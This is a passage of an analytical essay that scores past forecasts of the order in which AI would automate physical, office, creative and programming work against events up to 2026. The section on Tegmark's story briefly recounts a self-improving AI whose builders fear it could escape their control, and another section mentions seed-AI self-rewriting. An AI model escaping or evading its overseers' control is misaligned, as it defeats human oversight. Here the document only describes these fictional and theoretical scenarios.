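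His forecast for art was the most accurate of these. In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with a neural network for $432,500, and image generators became popular in 2022, about three years after his date. The household robots he predicted are at least seven years late, and people still did nearly all the driving in 2026. To get an order of arrival from the trend in computing power, he and Moravec each had to judge which tasks needed the most computing, and they judged differently.

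### Cars soon, with creative expression left to people

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) describes how AI might change a typical North American city over the following fifteen years. It was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a series hosted by Stanford University. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, chaired the panel of seventeen experts who wrote it. The panel included Astro Teller, who ran the laboratory where Google had developed its self-driving cars, and Rodney Brooks, who had co-founded the company that made the Roomba.

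"Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace", the panel wrote, and its members thought the change might come suddenly enough to surprise the public. They cited a forecast of wide adoption by 2020 and suggested that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. Brooks signed this report sixteen months before he published his much more cautious predictions about driverless taxis, so the joint report may not represent each signer's best guess.

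The panel was much more cautious about homes. It expected robots to deliver packages and clean offices, but thought expensive and unreliable hardware would restrict them to narrow uses for the foreseeable future. Earlier hopes for home robots had mostly gone unmet. Houses have stairs and single steps, hardly anyone had studied how robots could move around real ones, and few household applications were appealing enough for people to pay for.

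The panel based its order on the obstacles it saw in each area. These were building safe, reliable hardware for cars and robots, working smoothly with professionals in medicine and education, and gaining public trust in policing. Cars seemed closest to overcoming theirs because carmakers already had cheap sensors and large amounts of traffic data, and because computers could recognise and track objects almost as well as people in well-defined tests. The panel expected better planning software to follow. Research teams had failed to finish a desert course in 2004, but Google's cars were driving on city streets only a few years later, and the panel expected similar progress to continue.

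The panel also noted that neural networks had barely begun to influence robotics, largely because engineers found it hard to collect large sets of labelled examples. This was a good explanation, and the same reasoning could have led the panel to expect rapid progress in writing and pictures, which were plentiful on the internet. The panel did expect machines to move from answering set phrases to holding conversations, and it thought new tools would help amateurs compose music or choreograph dances. But it thought people would increasingly concentrate on what machines did less well, including "complex reasoning and creative expression".

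This rested on an assumption about how AI develops. The panel wrote that no general-purpose AI existed and that each application took years of specialised research. On that view, systems for writing essays, writing code and answering legal questions would be three separate projects, each with its own delays. Less than four years after the report, GPT-3 could attempt all three. The panel also observed, accurately, that researchers were paying less attention to automated theorem proving, but within ten years AI agents were settling open questions in mathematics.

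The panel chose 2030 as its horizon, so some of its forecasts are still open. It was wrong that self-driving cars would "soon" be commonplace. Ten years later, Waymo ran a real service, but it was not commonplace in a typical city. The forecast for homes was good. The panel suggested that new research on robot arms would reach homes "perhaps around 2025", and small pilots of cleaning humanoids followed in 2026. Its least accurate belief was that complex reasoning and creative expression would remain with people, since both were among the areas where AI advanced most.

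In *Forecasts of AI and Future Jobs in 2030*, Halal, Kolber and Davies (2016) gave numerical estimates for a similar view. They asked 53 experts from TechCast, a forecasting group, to estimate how the workforce of rich countries would be divided in 2030.

| Share of the workforce | 2012 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work, including factory jobs, most clerical jobs and truck driving | 35% | 17% |
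| Complex manual work, such as cooking, cleaning and repairs | 19% | 18% |
| Service and knowledge work, such as teaching, law and medicine | 34% | 31% |
| Creative work | 4% | 15% |
| Living on a guaranteed income | 0% | 8% |
| Unemployed | 8% | 11% |

The experts expected routine work to shrink by half and creative work to almost quadruple. They had first read background notes in which TechCast described creative work as hard to automate and likely to grow, so their answers were not independent of TechCast's view. The boundaries between the categories were also unclear. Halal and colleagues put the arts under service and knowledge work in the notes, but listed artists under creative work when they discussed the results. The experts' estimates of the creative share varied widely, with an average of 15% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

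The reasoning behind an employment forecast for 2030 can be judged now, even though 2030 is still to come and employment doesn't directly measure what machines can do. The assumption that complex manual work would resist automation has held up well so far, but the assumption that machines couldn't do creative work has not.

Jonathan Kolber and Owen Davies, two of the article's three authors, disagreed with most of the experts. They pointed out that software already wrote business and sports stories for 30 major news outlets and had found new mathematical proofs. They argued that some of this would count as creativity if a person did it. They expected outstanding inventors, researchers and artists to still be working in 2030, but thought that machines would soon do most other people's work better. They were too pessimistic about jobs, at least as of 2026, but they had noticed the right evidence.

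### Robots last, but art still safe

PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?* (2018) reversed part of the expected order, dividing automation into three waves. In an "algorithm" wave, lasting until the early 2020s, computers would take over simple calculations and the analysis of structured data. An "augmentation" wave, lasting until the late 2020s, would automate more clerical work and bring robots into controlled spaces such as warehouses. An "autonomy" wave, lasting until the mid-2030s, would automate driving, construction and other physical work in changing surroundings. PwC estimated that about 3% of jobs would be at risk in the first wave, rising to around 20% by the end of the second and 30% by the end of the third.

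This was a sensible order for office data and robots, and PwC's dates for driving now look more realistic than the car companies' dates. But PwC had no separate wave for writing or pictures. Software that drafted reports and drew illustrations arrived during the first two waves but didn't clearly belong to either.

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before becoming a technology investor, gave a fuller explanation for a similar order. In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from his book *AI Superpowers*, Lee (2018) distinguished four waves: internet, business, perception and autonomous AI. Internet AI recommends products and articles. Business AI uses a company's records, for example to predict which borrowers will repay a loan. Perception AI recognises speech, faces and objects. Autonomous AI combines these abilities to drive vehicles and handle objects,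 and Lee called it the most important wave "but also the most difficult".

Kai-Fu Lee expected the waves to overlap. IEEE ComSoc's *SVIEF Kai-Fu Lee Keynote* summarises a speech in which he dated the start of business AI to 2004, perception AI to 2011 and autonomous AI to 2015. He told Capgemini, a consultancy, that each of the four waves would affect about 10% of jobs.

Lee's order depended on data. People label an example for the machine every time they buy a product or ignore an advertisement. Bank and hospital records already include outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid. Perception requires new data from cameras and microphones, and autonomy requires all of this data and a machine that can act on it.

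He had a second reason for expecting robots to arrive slowly. In a passage that QuoteWise's *Kai Fu Lee* reproduces, he wrote that robotics combines mechanical engineering, perception and fine movement. He thought engineers could solve these problems, but not nearly as quickly as they could write software for white-collar tasks. Someone would then have to ship each robot, install it and repair it on site, whereas a software company can send an update to every customer overnight.

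Lee therefore expected much office work to be automated early. According to MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he told a conference that AI would be able to do half of current job tasks within 10 to 15 years, including many in white-collar jobs. He also considered some blue-collar jobs at risk. Plus' review of his book, *AI Superpowers*, lists truckers and warehouse staff alongside accountants, paralegals and radiologists.

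In *We Are Here To Create*, Lee (2018) expected software to write short news items better than reporters and to put translators out of work. He expected creative work to remain human, including writing books and films, telling stories, finding cures and doing brilliant marketing, and he suggested that creating might be the reason people exist. In an interview with WBUR (2018), a Boston radio station, he described AI as a "number cruncher" that outperforms people at a single task. He saw room for human compassion in jobs such as nursing and teaching, where nobody could measure a result as right or wrong, or as money made or lost.

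Lee's theory was better than the conclusion he drew from it. Language models learn to write by predicting the next word. This is a single task, and the text supplies the right answer, so every page on the internet is already labelled. By Lee's own test, it should have been one of the easiest things for a machine to learn. He seems to have overlooked this because he thought of the task as writing a story, which has no agreed score.

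He also misjudged how soon the next major advance would come. Lee argued that deep learning was AI's only real breakthrough in about sixty years, and that nobody could predict another. He saw most of the recent progress as new applications of mature technology. But Google researchers had described the transformer, the type of neural network on which OpenAI built GPT-3, in June 2017, nine months before he made this argument, and even someone with Lee's experience could miss its importance while it was new.

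By 2026 the four waves had come largely in the order he predicted. Recommendation systems, credit scoring and speech recognition were all in wide use before driverless taxis, and household robots came last. He was also right about short news items. He was partly right about longer creative work, since AI agents were still poor at books and story films in 2026. He was wrong about pictures and songs, and about at least one kind of scientific discovery, mathematics.

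Lee returned to the subject in 2021 with *AI 2041*, a collection of ten short stories produced with the novelist Chen Qiufan. The stories all take place around 2041, so they do not form a sequence. In one, a teenager in Sri Lanka remotely steers real cars when their software can't cope, at first believing he is playing a game. Waymo's remote staff do a less dramatic version of this job. In his commentary, published three months after GitHub previewed Copilot, Lee still named creativity, empathy and dexterity as abilities that AI would struggle with in 2041, and dexterity has so far proved the best choice of the three.

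### What nine chosen documents can show

| Document | Driving and robots | Routine office work | Writing and art | Order compared with events by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commission, 1966 | No order | No order | No order | Nothing to score |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots for most simple chores by 2010 | Computers had done clerks' work since the 1950s | No separate date; general reasoning by about 2040 | Wrong; software could reason widely before robots could do chores |
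| Kurzweil, 1999 | Highway driving by 2009; most driving and housework by 2019 | No clear place | Machine artists by 2019 | Close for art; far too early for driving and housework |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, 2016 | Cars "soon"; narrow home robots until 2030 | Gradual loss of tasks | Mostly for people | Right about homes; wrong about creative work |
| Halal and colleagues, 2016 | Fewer truck drivers by 2030; complex manual work stable | Large losses by 2030 | A growing field for people | Right so far about manual work; wrong about creative work |
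| PwC, 2018 | Mostly by the mid-2030s | During the 2020s | No separate wave | Right to put robots after office data; writing and art missing |
| Lee, 2018 | Last of four waves | Early waves | Short news items automated; books and films safe | Right about the waves; partly wrong about creative work |
| Millennium Project, 2019 | No order | No order | No order | Nothing to score |
| *AI 2041*, 2021 | No sequence; dexterity still weak in 2041 | No sequence | No sequence; creativity still weak in 2041 | No order to score; wrong about creativity |

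Programming has no column because hardly any of these authors gave it a date. Moravec expected thousands of human programmers to build the simulators for his third generation of robots. Kolber and Davies gave jobs at companies such as Google as an example of creative work, and worried that few people had the mathematical and technical skills for them. Neither source suggested that programmers might be among the first to have machines do much of their work.

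These nine documents were selected from prominent forecasts and are not a random sample. A random sample would require a list of everything published about the future of automation, and no such list exists. The share of the nine that put robots before art therefore can't show what share of experts did so. Forecasts may also become prominent partly because of their content, such as a bold date or a reassuring message about human creativity.

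The authors did not form their opinions independently, either, so the nine documents provide less evidence than nine separate judgments would. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson sat on the Stanford panel, and TechCast's experts read a quotation from him about manual jobs before they gave their estimates. Kolber and Davies cited research from the University of Oxford on how many jobs computers could take over.

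Even a hand-picked set of forecasts can disprove a claim about what every forecaster expected. PwC and Lee did not expect robots first, and Kurzweil did not expect art last. Other forecasters went further and expected software or media work to be among the early capabilities. Because the forecasts were hand-picked, they can't show how common such views were.

The documents also show that the expected order combined two separate beliefs, one about how soon autonomous machines would arrive and one about whether creative work would remain human. The Stanford panel thought driverless cars were close, while Lee thought autonomous machines would be the hardest kind of AI to build, but both expected creative work to remain largely human. Someone who correctly expected robots to develop slowly could therefore still be surprised by a machine that wrote and drew.

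## Forecasters who expected thinking work to be automated first

Between 1958 and 2021, several forecasters came closer to predicting the reversal than Kai-Fu Lee or PwC did. They argued that machines would take over at least some highly regarded thinking work before they could tidy a house. Their reasons matter more than their number, because these cases are also hand-picked and a forecast that was right by luck doesn't help predict the next capability.

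### Herbert Simon on theorems, hands and legs

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, made the earliest of these forecasts. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics admired. They had written a program that proved theorems in logic by searching through possible steps, and they expected similar methods to work for other difficult thinking. Their dates were far too early, since William McCune's program didn't settle the Robbins conjecture until 1996 and no computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. They did much better at choosing tasks that would be automated early, as both events came about thirty years before robots began folding towels commercially.

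In a 1960 essay, Simon considered what work people would still do in 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the central passage. Simon observed that machines had already replaced human muscle and many simple, repetitive uses of eye, brain and hand. He thought people kept their greatest advantage in flexible, general problem-solving, then in the flexible use of their senses and hands, then in walking to wherever those abilities were needed, "on rough terrain as well as smooth".

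Simon is only partly an exception, because general problem-solving comes first on his list. He was also writing about comparative advantage, which depends on what people do relatively well. Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 100 reports or clean two rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to clean a room it could write 50 reports, while the person could write only one, so the person should do the cleaning. Simon could therefore predict in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and still expect people to keep working with their hands.

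In 2002, Langlois thought the essay had held up remarkably well. He expected people to move into work that evolution had prepared them for, including judging ambiguous situations, seeing and moving around. He expected machines to take the well-defined tasks, and narrow machines to remain cheaper to build than general ones. Language models have since weakened the economic part of this argument, because a company can train one model and sell it for writing letters, contracts and code. Of the three human advantages on Simon's list, the flexible use of senses and hands has lasted best. People have lost more of their advantage in using their legs, at least on smooth ground, where a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in April 2026 faster than any person has.

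### The radiologist and the housekeeper

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued in a 2009 book that a radiologist was at greater risk of automation than a housekeeper, even though an American radiologist trains for at least thirteen years after high school and a housekeeper needs no formal education.

A radiologist mostly examines images that a scanner produces at a known scale and angle. A housekeeping robot would have to recognise hundreds or thousands of household objects and know where each belongs. Ford used a pair of sunglasses as an example. They might be open or folded, with the lenses up or down, or tangled in something else, and the robot would have to pick them up, fold them and put them in their case. He concluded that how long a person trained for a job was no guide to how hard it was to automate.

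Ford called a job like the radiologist's a "software job" because a computer with no moving parts could in principle do it. Such jobs also tend to pay well, which gives employers more reason to automate them. He expected legal research to be an early target and thought automation might reach many of the best-paid workers first.

Ford's reasoning about housekeepers and legal research has held up, but he was wrong about radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had authorised hundreds of AI tools for radiology, yet hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year. Ford had argued that automating 20% of the work would immediately eliminate one radiology job in five, but that is true only if the number of scans stays the same. If each scan takes 20% less work and doctors order 25% more scans, the total work is unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and hospitals need as many radiologists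 as before.

Ford kept giving this warning after his later book, *Rise of the Robots*, came out in 2015. According to Radiology Business' *Author warns radiology ‘can be automated quite easily’*, he advised students to choose health care jobs that involve mobility, dexterity and contact with patients. The advice correctly identified work that would be hard to automate, but it could have steered a student away from radiology, a growing profession.

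In 2009 Ford thought truck drivers' jobs were safe for the time being, chiefly because the public would not accept 50-ton driverless lorries and the Teamsters union would resist them. Driverless freight did come slowly, but a stronger reason was that the vehicles were not reliable enough for most of that time. He was too optimistic about shelf-stocking robots, which he thought were possible in the near future because supermarkets have wide aisles, smooth floors and barcodes. People still stocked most shelves in 2026.

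### A computer that manages the restaurant

In his 2003 novella *Manna*, Marshall Brain imagined computers replacing managers before they replaced the people who cook and clean. A fast-food chain installs a program called Manna, which is connected to the tills and the time clock. It uses the number of customers to predict when the bins will fill up or the toilets will need cleaning, then directs each employee through a headset, one small step at a time. The chain soon dismisses more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers.

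The software doesn't need robots because the employees do the seeing and handling. In an early edition of the story, Manna goes into use in May 2010 and spreads to nearly every large employer of minimum-wage workers by about 2014. Researchers make a breakthrough in computer vision in 2016, a company sells a cheap vision chip in late 2023, and by 2030 most large retailers are replacing staff with robots as fast as they can.

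Employers adopted software that sets shifts and directs drivers and warehouse staff well before they had general-purpose robots, so Brain had the order partly right. But in 2026 restaurants still had human managers and airliners still had human pilots, although the story has pilots gone by 2015.

Brain's forecast of the chip was surprisingly good. He expected it to perform 10 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers and cost $8,000. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, the H100, could perform about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and cost around $30,000. Brain's forecast, made twenty years earlier, was too optimistic by a factor of about five on speed and four on price.

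However, the robots Brain predicted did not follow. He believed that robotic hands with fine control were easy to make and that only vision was missing. In his story, hundreds of manufacturers show robots that drive taxis, cook, paint rooms and build houses within a year of the chip's release. In reality, neural networks greatly improved object recognition from about 2012, but a decade and a half later robots were still slow at folding clothes. Like Moravec in 1999, Brain expected that once computers were powerful enough, robots would become able to do most physical work all at once.

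Real kitchens have adopted robots one task at a time. Fortune (2026) describes machines that make fried rice, prepare salads or core avocados, and Flippy, a kitchen robot from Miso Robotics. Miso's chief executive says Flippy works twice as fast as a person. At the start of 2026, Miso bought Zignyl, whose software will let a restaurant manage Flippy, staff schedules and payroll from one app. The robot and the scheduling software are arriving together, not thirteen years apart as in the story.

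*Manna* also involves less automation of skilled thinking than it first appears to. In the second chapter, Brain has the program divide surgery and legal work into small steps, so that hospitals can use cheaper technicians for many of them. The program supervises the steps, but people still perform the operations. The management work it takes over is mostly checking stock, assigning jobs and timing them, which a programmer could write rules for. Brain's forecast is therefore closer to the expected order than to a forecast that machines would write or make discoveries.

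### Programs that write better programs

A different line of thought put programming near the beginning. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Because Good's machine surpasses people at every skill, he did not predict that machines would learn programming first, but later writers did. In the early 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a modest program that would understand and rewrite its own code until it became far more capable.

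The physicist Max Tegmark turned this idea into a story, *The Last Invention of Man*, published in Nautilus in 2017. A secret group called the Omegas builds an AI, Prometheus, that is weak at many things but exceptionally good at programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, and it finishes redesigning itself for the first time within an hour. By two that afternoon, its fifth version astonishes them.

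That evening the Omegas put Prometheus to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn small sums for tasks such as transcribing recordings and labelling pictures. Prometheus can do about half the types of task acceptably. The Omegas earn more than $2 for each dollar they spend on computing, and they reinvest their earnings every eight hours until they are making about $1 million a day. Prometheus then learns to make animated films, and within three months the Omegas' media company is taking in over $100 million a day.

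Tegmark's order of programming, small online tasks and media is closer to what happened than most of the older forecasts. He also had a good reason for it, which is that the Omegas want purely digital products because factories would slow them down. Prometheus learns from a copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia and videos, and companies later trained language models and image generators on similar material.

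But physical work comes late in the story partly because the Omegas fear that Prometheus could escape, which doesn't imply that robots are hard to build. They hire human scientists and engineers to develop its inventions instead of building robotic factories that it could control. They also reject computer games for the same reason, even though they think Prometheus could make one in a day. Films were harder to make than Tegmark suggested, since AI still struggled with even very short story films in August 2026.

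The self-improvement theorists were right that programming would matter early, but they expected AI systems to become good at it by redesigning themselves. Codex instead learned from large collections of published human code, which made early progress possible and which the theory did not account for. A language model's abilities also depend on billions of learned numbers, so rewriting a few lines of its source code cannot make it much better. Engineers have to train it further or train a new model, which takes a great deal of computing and often months of work.

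### Matching patents with jobs

The economist Michael Webb tried to measure which jobs AI would affect instead of imagining them. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compared the wording of patents with the wording of job descriptions. A phrase such as "diagnose disease" can describe both an invention and part of a doctor's work, so many matching phrases suggest that inventors are working on what people in that job do. The method has five steps:

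1. Webb searched patent titles and abstracts for terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning", and found 16,485 AI patents. Separate searches found about 114,000 robot patents and 1.4 million software patents.
2. A program extracted each verb and its object from the titles. "Method for diagnosing diseases" became the pair "diagnose, disease". The AI patents yielded 8,264 pairs.
3. The same program extracted pairs from the task descriptions in O*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne had used. Most occupations had between 20 and 40.
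4. Webb grouped the nouns into broad categories, so that a patent about mammals could match a task involving animals.
5. Each pair in a job received a score equal to the share of similar pairs among the patents. The job's exposure was the average of these scores, with more weight on frequent and important tasks.

Precision agriculture technicians, who help farmers use sensors and satellite data, show how the average works. One of their tasks is to find areas that need pesticide by analysing data on insect movements. It has a weight of 0.038 and contains three pairs, which score 0.234%, 0.469% and 0.502%, or 1.205% in total. Another task, keeping records, has a weight of 0.049 and a single pair that scores zero. If the job consisted only of these two tasks, its exposure would be:

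(0.038 × 1.205% + 0.049 × 0%) ÷ (0.038 × 3 + 0.049 × 1) ≈ 0.28%

Webb calculated the scores without using wages. When he later compared the scores with wages, robot exposure was highest in low-paid jobs, software exposure in middle-paid jobs, and AI exposure in jobs at around the 90th percentile of wages. The verbs in the patents explain the difference. Robot patents were about cleaning, welding, carrying and moving things, and manual jobs tend to pay less. Ordinary software patents were about storing and recording information, as clerks do. AI patents were about recognising, predicting, detecting and classifying, which are common tasks for engineers, analysts and scientists.

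This was an impressive result for 2019, but Webb predicted the pay level of the exposed jobs more accurately than the jobs themselves. Power plant operators, chemical engineers and credit analysts had high exposure to AI. So did astronomers, though Webb thought AI was more likely to be a useful tool for them than to replace them. University professors and chief executives had low exposure, yet much of a professor's work is reading, writing and explaining, which language models could soon help with. Webb's patent data came from October 2017, four months after Google researchers described the transformer, so hardly any of the patents could have reflected it.

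Webb's explanation of what AI could learn was better than the patent scores in some respects. He argued that AI needs data, a goal that a computer can evaluate and some way to act on the world, and he pointed out that tidying a room has no easily measured goal. But he also thought that trial-and-error learning suited robots' movement and handling of objects better than product development or public relations, because robots are easier to simulate than people. Simulation did help robots to walk and run, but language models learned to draft advertisements and press releases from existing text, without needing to simulate people.

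Matching pairs of words can miss tasks that people describe in different terms. Liu et al. (2025) avoid this by converting whole patents and task descriptions into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They measure the angle between two vectors, so "inspect a contract" and "review an agreement" can count as similar even though they share no important words. They use this method to track how new inventions overlapped with the work in American occupations from 1850 to 2010. The method cannot detect a capability that nobody has yet described in a patent.

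### Linking AI tests to human abilities

In 2018, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked measures of progress in AI research to the abilities that O*NET lists for each job, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. For a 2021 version, they asked online workers which of 52 abilities were related to each of ten AI applications, including translation, image recognition and language modelling. An ability scored higher if it was related to more applications. A job's exposure to AI was the average score of its abilities, weighted by each ability's importance to the job and the level the job required.

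Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries among the most exposed occupations, and dancers, fitness trainers and builders' helpers among the least. This resembles the reversal, but partly because none of the ten applications Felten and colleagues included was a robot that handles objects. Jobs that depend on strength and dexterity were bound to score low, however close robots were to doing them. The scores are useful for comparing office jobs, but they are weak evidence that office work would change before manual work.

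The two approaches could also give opposite answers about whether a particular job was exposed to AI. Epoch AI compared several measures of exposure and found that even the closest pair shared only 8% of their variation. Webb's scores and the 2018 scores from Felten and colleagues were essentially unrelated. Both still had some success with early hiring data, since companies with many exposed jobs advertised more AI positions and fewer exposed ones.

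### Two forecasts made after GPT-3

In May 2020, within days of OpenAI's description of GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published an essay called *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen argued that researchers could get much more general intelligence out of existing kinds of neural network simply by making them larger and training them on more data. A few months earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found a regular pattern in how language models improve. Their prediction error, or loss, falls as the number of adjustable values in the network, N, rises:

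loss is proportional to N^(−0.076)

GPT-3 was about 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. Since 117^(−0.076) ≈ 0.70, the formula implies a loss about 30% lower, provided data and computing also increase enough.

Branwen explained why this should produce new abilities. At first, a model can reduce its errors by learning spelling and common phrases. The remaining errors are in places where the next word depends on a fact, a calculation or a character's motives. A model can reliably predict what follows "17 × 24 =" only if it has some way of multiplying. Further improvement in prediction should therefore require something increasingly like reasoning.

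This argument has held up very well, but the reversal was already partly visible when Branwen published it. GPT-3 could write short news articles, while robots still struggled with laundry. The smooth fall in average error also didn't show which skill would come next or when. Branwen correctly predicted that progress would continue, at a time when many researchers thought GPT-3 was an expensive curiosity. Branwen's interest in machine writing predated GPT-3 and included training GPT-2 to write poetry in 2019.

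Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, made more specific predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021. He expected large companies to have entertaining but unreliable chatbots in 2022, and to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model in 2023. Programmers would combine many uses of a model into "bureaucracies", in which each use handled part of a larger task. By 2026, capable AI assistants would be common.

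ChatGPT, the cost of training GPT-4 and the coding agents of 2025 all fit these predictions fairly well. Kokotajlo was less accurate about 2024, when he expected excitement about AI to fade and companies to stop training much larger models for a time. He expected AI to match experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also didn't foresee how quickly AI would advance in mathematics.

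Kokotajlo had evidence that Ford and Webb lacked. By August 2021 he could read GPT-3's writing, look at pictures from the first DALL•E and watch Copilot suggest code. But evidence alone does not explain his success, because Kai-Fu Lee still doubted that AI would be creative when *AI 2041* came out a month later. Lee probably finished most of the book before Copilot appeared, but GPT-3 had been public for over a year. Kokotajlo did better than Lee because he took the recent trend seriously enough to work out what each further year of it would produce.

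### Good reasons and lucky ones

A reason deserves more credit if it also works for tasks the forecaster did not have in mind. Ford's distinction between software and hardware jobs does this fairly well, since it applies to illustrators and programmers as well as radiologists. Simon's emphasis on hands does too. By contrast, robots come late in Tegmark's story only because his characters are cautious about the AI escaping, and Felten and colleagues' low scores for manual work depend on which applications they chose.

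| Forecast | What it got right | Was the reason sound? | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1958 and 1960 | Theorems and chess early; hands a lasting human advantage | Mostly | Dates decades too early; general problem-solving placed first among human advantages |
| Brain, 2003 | Software directing workers before robots replace them | Partly; hands were as hard as vision | Most robots arriving together |
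| Ford, 2009 | Office work easier to automate than housework | Yes for capability; less so for trucks | Fewer radiologists; shop robots soon |
| Self-improvement theories, 1965 onwards | Programming an early skill, in the later versions | Mostly luck; models learned from human code | Programs rewriting themselves |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Programming and digital products before physical work | Partly; the delay to robots was a matter of plot | Films within days |
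| Webb, 2019 | Well-paid work more exposed to AI than to robots | Partly; patents reflected prediction, not writing | Low scores for professors |
| Felten and colleagues, 2018 and 2021 | Office work more exposed than manual work | Partly built into the method | No robots to compare with |
| Branwen, 2020 | Continued gains from larger language models | Yes, with GPT-3 as evidence | No order or dates for particular skills |
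| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Chatbots, then assistants | Yes, with later evidence than most | A lull in 2024; mathematics missing |

Even the sound reasons were too broad to predict the order in which AI would learn thinking tasks. Ford's distinction puts drawing a picture, proving a theorem and planning a wedding in the same category, because none of them requires a robot. But AI could draw years before it could do research mathematics, and in August 2026 it was still doubtful whether AI could plan a wedding.

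## What the forecasts had in common, and why

Few forecasts follow the entire expected order, though Altman called it conventional wisdom. In the table below, "early" and "late" refer to each forecast's own sequence, and a dash means that kind of work isn't in the sequence. Kai-Fu Lee's essay and later book count as one forecast.

| Forecast | Physical work | Routine office work | Language | Coding | Creative work | Fit with expected order |
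|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1958–60 | Late | Early | – | – | Early (music) | None |
| Self-improvement theories, from 1965 | – | – | – | Early | – | None |
| Moravec, 1999 | Early | Already done | – | – | – | Part |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Early | – | Early (translation) | – | By 2019 | Part |
| Brain, 2003 | Late | Early | – | – | – | None |
| Ford, 2009 | Mostly late | Early | Early (legal research) | – | – | None |
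| Car companies, 2012–19 | Early (driving) | – | – | – | – | Part |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Mostly early | Early | Mixed | Middle to late | Late | Full |
| Altman, 2014 | – | Early (calculation) | – | – | Late | Part |
| Survey of researchers, 2016 | Early | Early (telephone banking) | Early (essays) | Early | Songs early, bestsellers late | Part |
| Stanford panel, 2016 | Cars early, homes late | Gradual | Gradual | – | Late | Full |
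| Halal and colleagues, 2016 | Trucks early, cleaning late | Early | – | – | Late | Full |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Late | Early (online tasks) | – | First | Early (films) | None |
| Brooks, 2018 | Late (driving) | – | – | – | – | None |
| PwC, 2018 | Late | Early | – | – | – | None |
| Lee, 2018 and 2021 | Late | Early | Early (short news, translation) | – | Late | Part |
| Branwen, 2020 | – | – | Early | – | – | None |
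| Kokotajlo, 2021 | – | – | Early | – | – | None |
| Webb, 2019; Felten and colleagues, 2018–21 | Exposure scores only | – | – | – | – | No order |
| US commission, 1966; Millennium Project, 2019 | – | – | – | – | – | No order |

Of these 22 cases, 18 place at least one kind of work in the order. Only three match the full expected order, and all three make an exception for some manual work, such as cleaning or repairs. Six match part of it, because they put robots or driving early or put the most original work late. The other nine do neither.

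The count only weakly supports the idea that nearly everyone put creative work late while opinion on robots was divided. Fourteen forecasts took a position on driving or general-purpose robots, and they split seven to seven. Of the nine that took a position on creative work, five put it late, three did not, and the 2016 survey was divided. But seven of the 18 forecasts in the table were included because they looked like exceptions. Among the remaining forecasts from the 2010s, three of eight put robots late, while none of six put creative work clearly early. The difference is real but small, and the sample was hand-picked.

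No forecast in the table put all language work late. Lee expected software to write short news items, and the surveyed researchers expected passable school essays within ten years. Frey and Osborne wrote that machines would soon do legal writing, and gave translators a 38% chance of automation but writers only 4%. Forecasters expected original creative work to come late, and did not expect the program that wrote routine documents to write poems as well. Omissions were at least as common as errors. Half of the 18 forecasts did not cover creative work, and only four gave coding a place in the order.

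### Rules that nobody can write down

Much of the reasoning behind these forecasts comes from a model of work that economists built to explain the past. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. Computers were much faster, but they too followed stored instructions that specified what to do in every case. A computer could therefore do a task if somebody could write out its rules.

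| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and dealing with people | Record-keeping, calculation, bank telling: computers replace workers | Diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

The model expresses the economic part in one equation:

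Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer power, N is nonroutine labour, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much nonroutine work matters. Computer power is added to routine labour, so one can replace the other. Suppose β is one half and there are 100 units of each kind of labour. Without computers, output is √(100 × 100) = 100, and one more unit of either kind of labour adds about 0.5. With 300 units of computer power, output is √(400 × 100) = 200. An extra unit of nonroutine labour now adds about 1, and an extra unit of routine labour only about 0.25. Cheap computing therefore raises the value of nonroutine skills and lowers the value of routine ones.

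American data fitted this well. From the 1970s, routine work declined and nonroutine thinking work grew, mostly in the industries that were adopting computers fastest. Autor and colleagues estimated that the model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. The model predicted total employment in particular trades less well. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), American employment in accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax services doubled between 1990 and 2024, even though software took over many of the tasks.

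The boundary between the columns came from the philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can drive without being able to explain how, and studying the theory of the motor car does not replace the skill. Polanyi made the same point about poetry, where the rules of rhyme do not contain what a reader learns from the poem. The argument that this limits computers is that they can only follow rules supplied by a programmer, and nobody can state the rules for driving or for writing a good poem, so computers can do neither.

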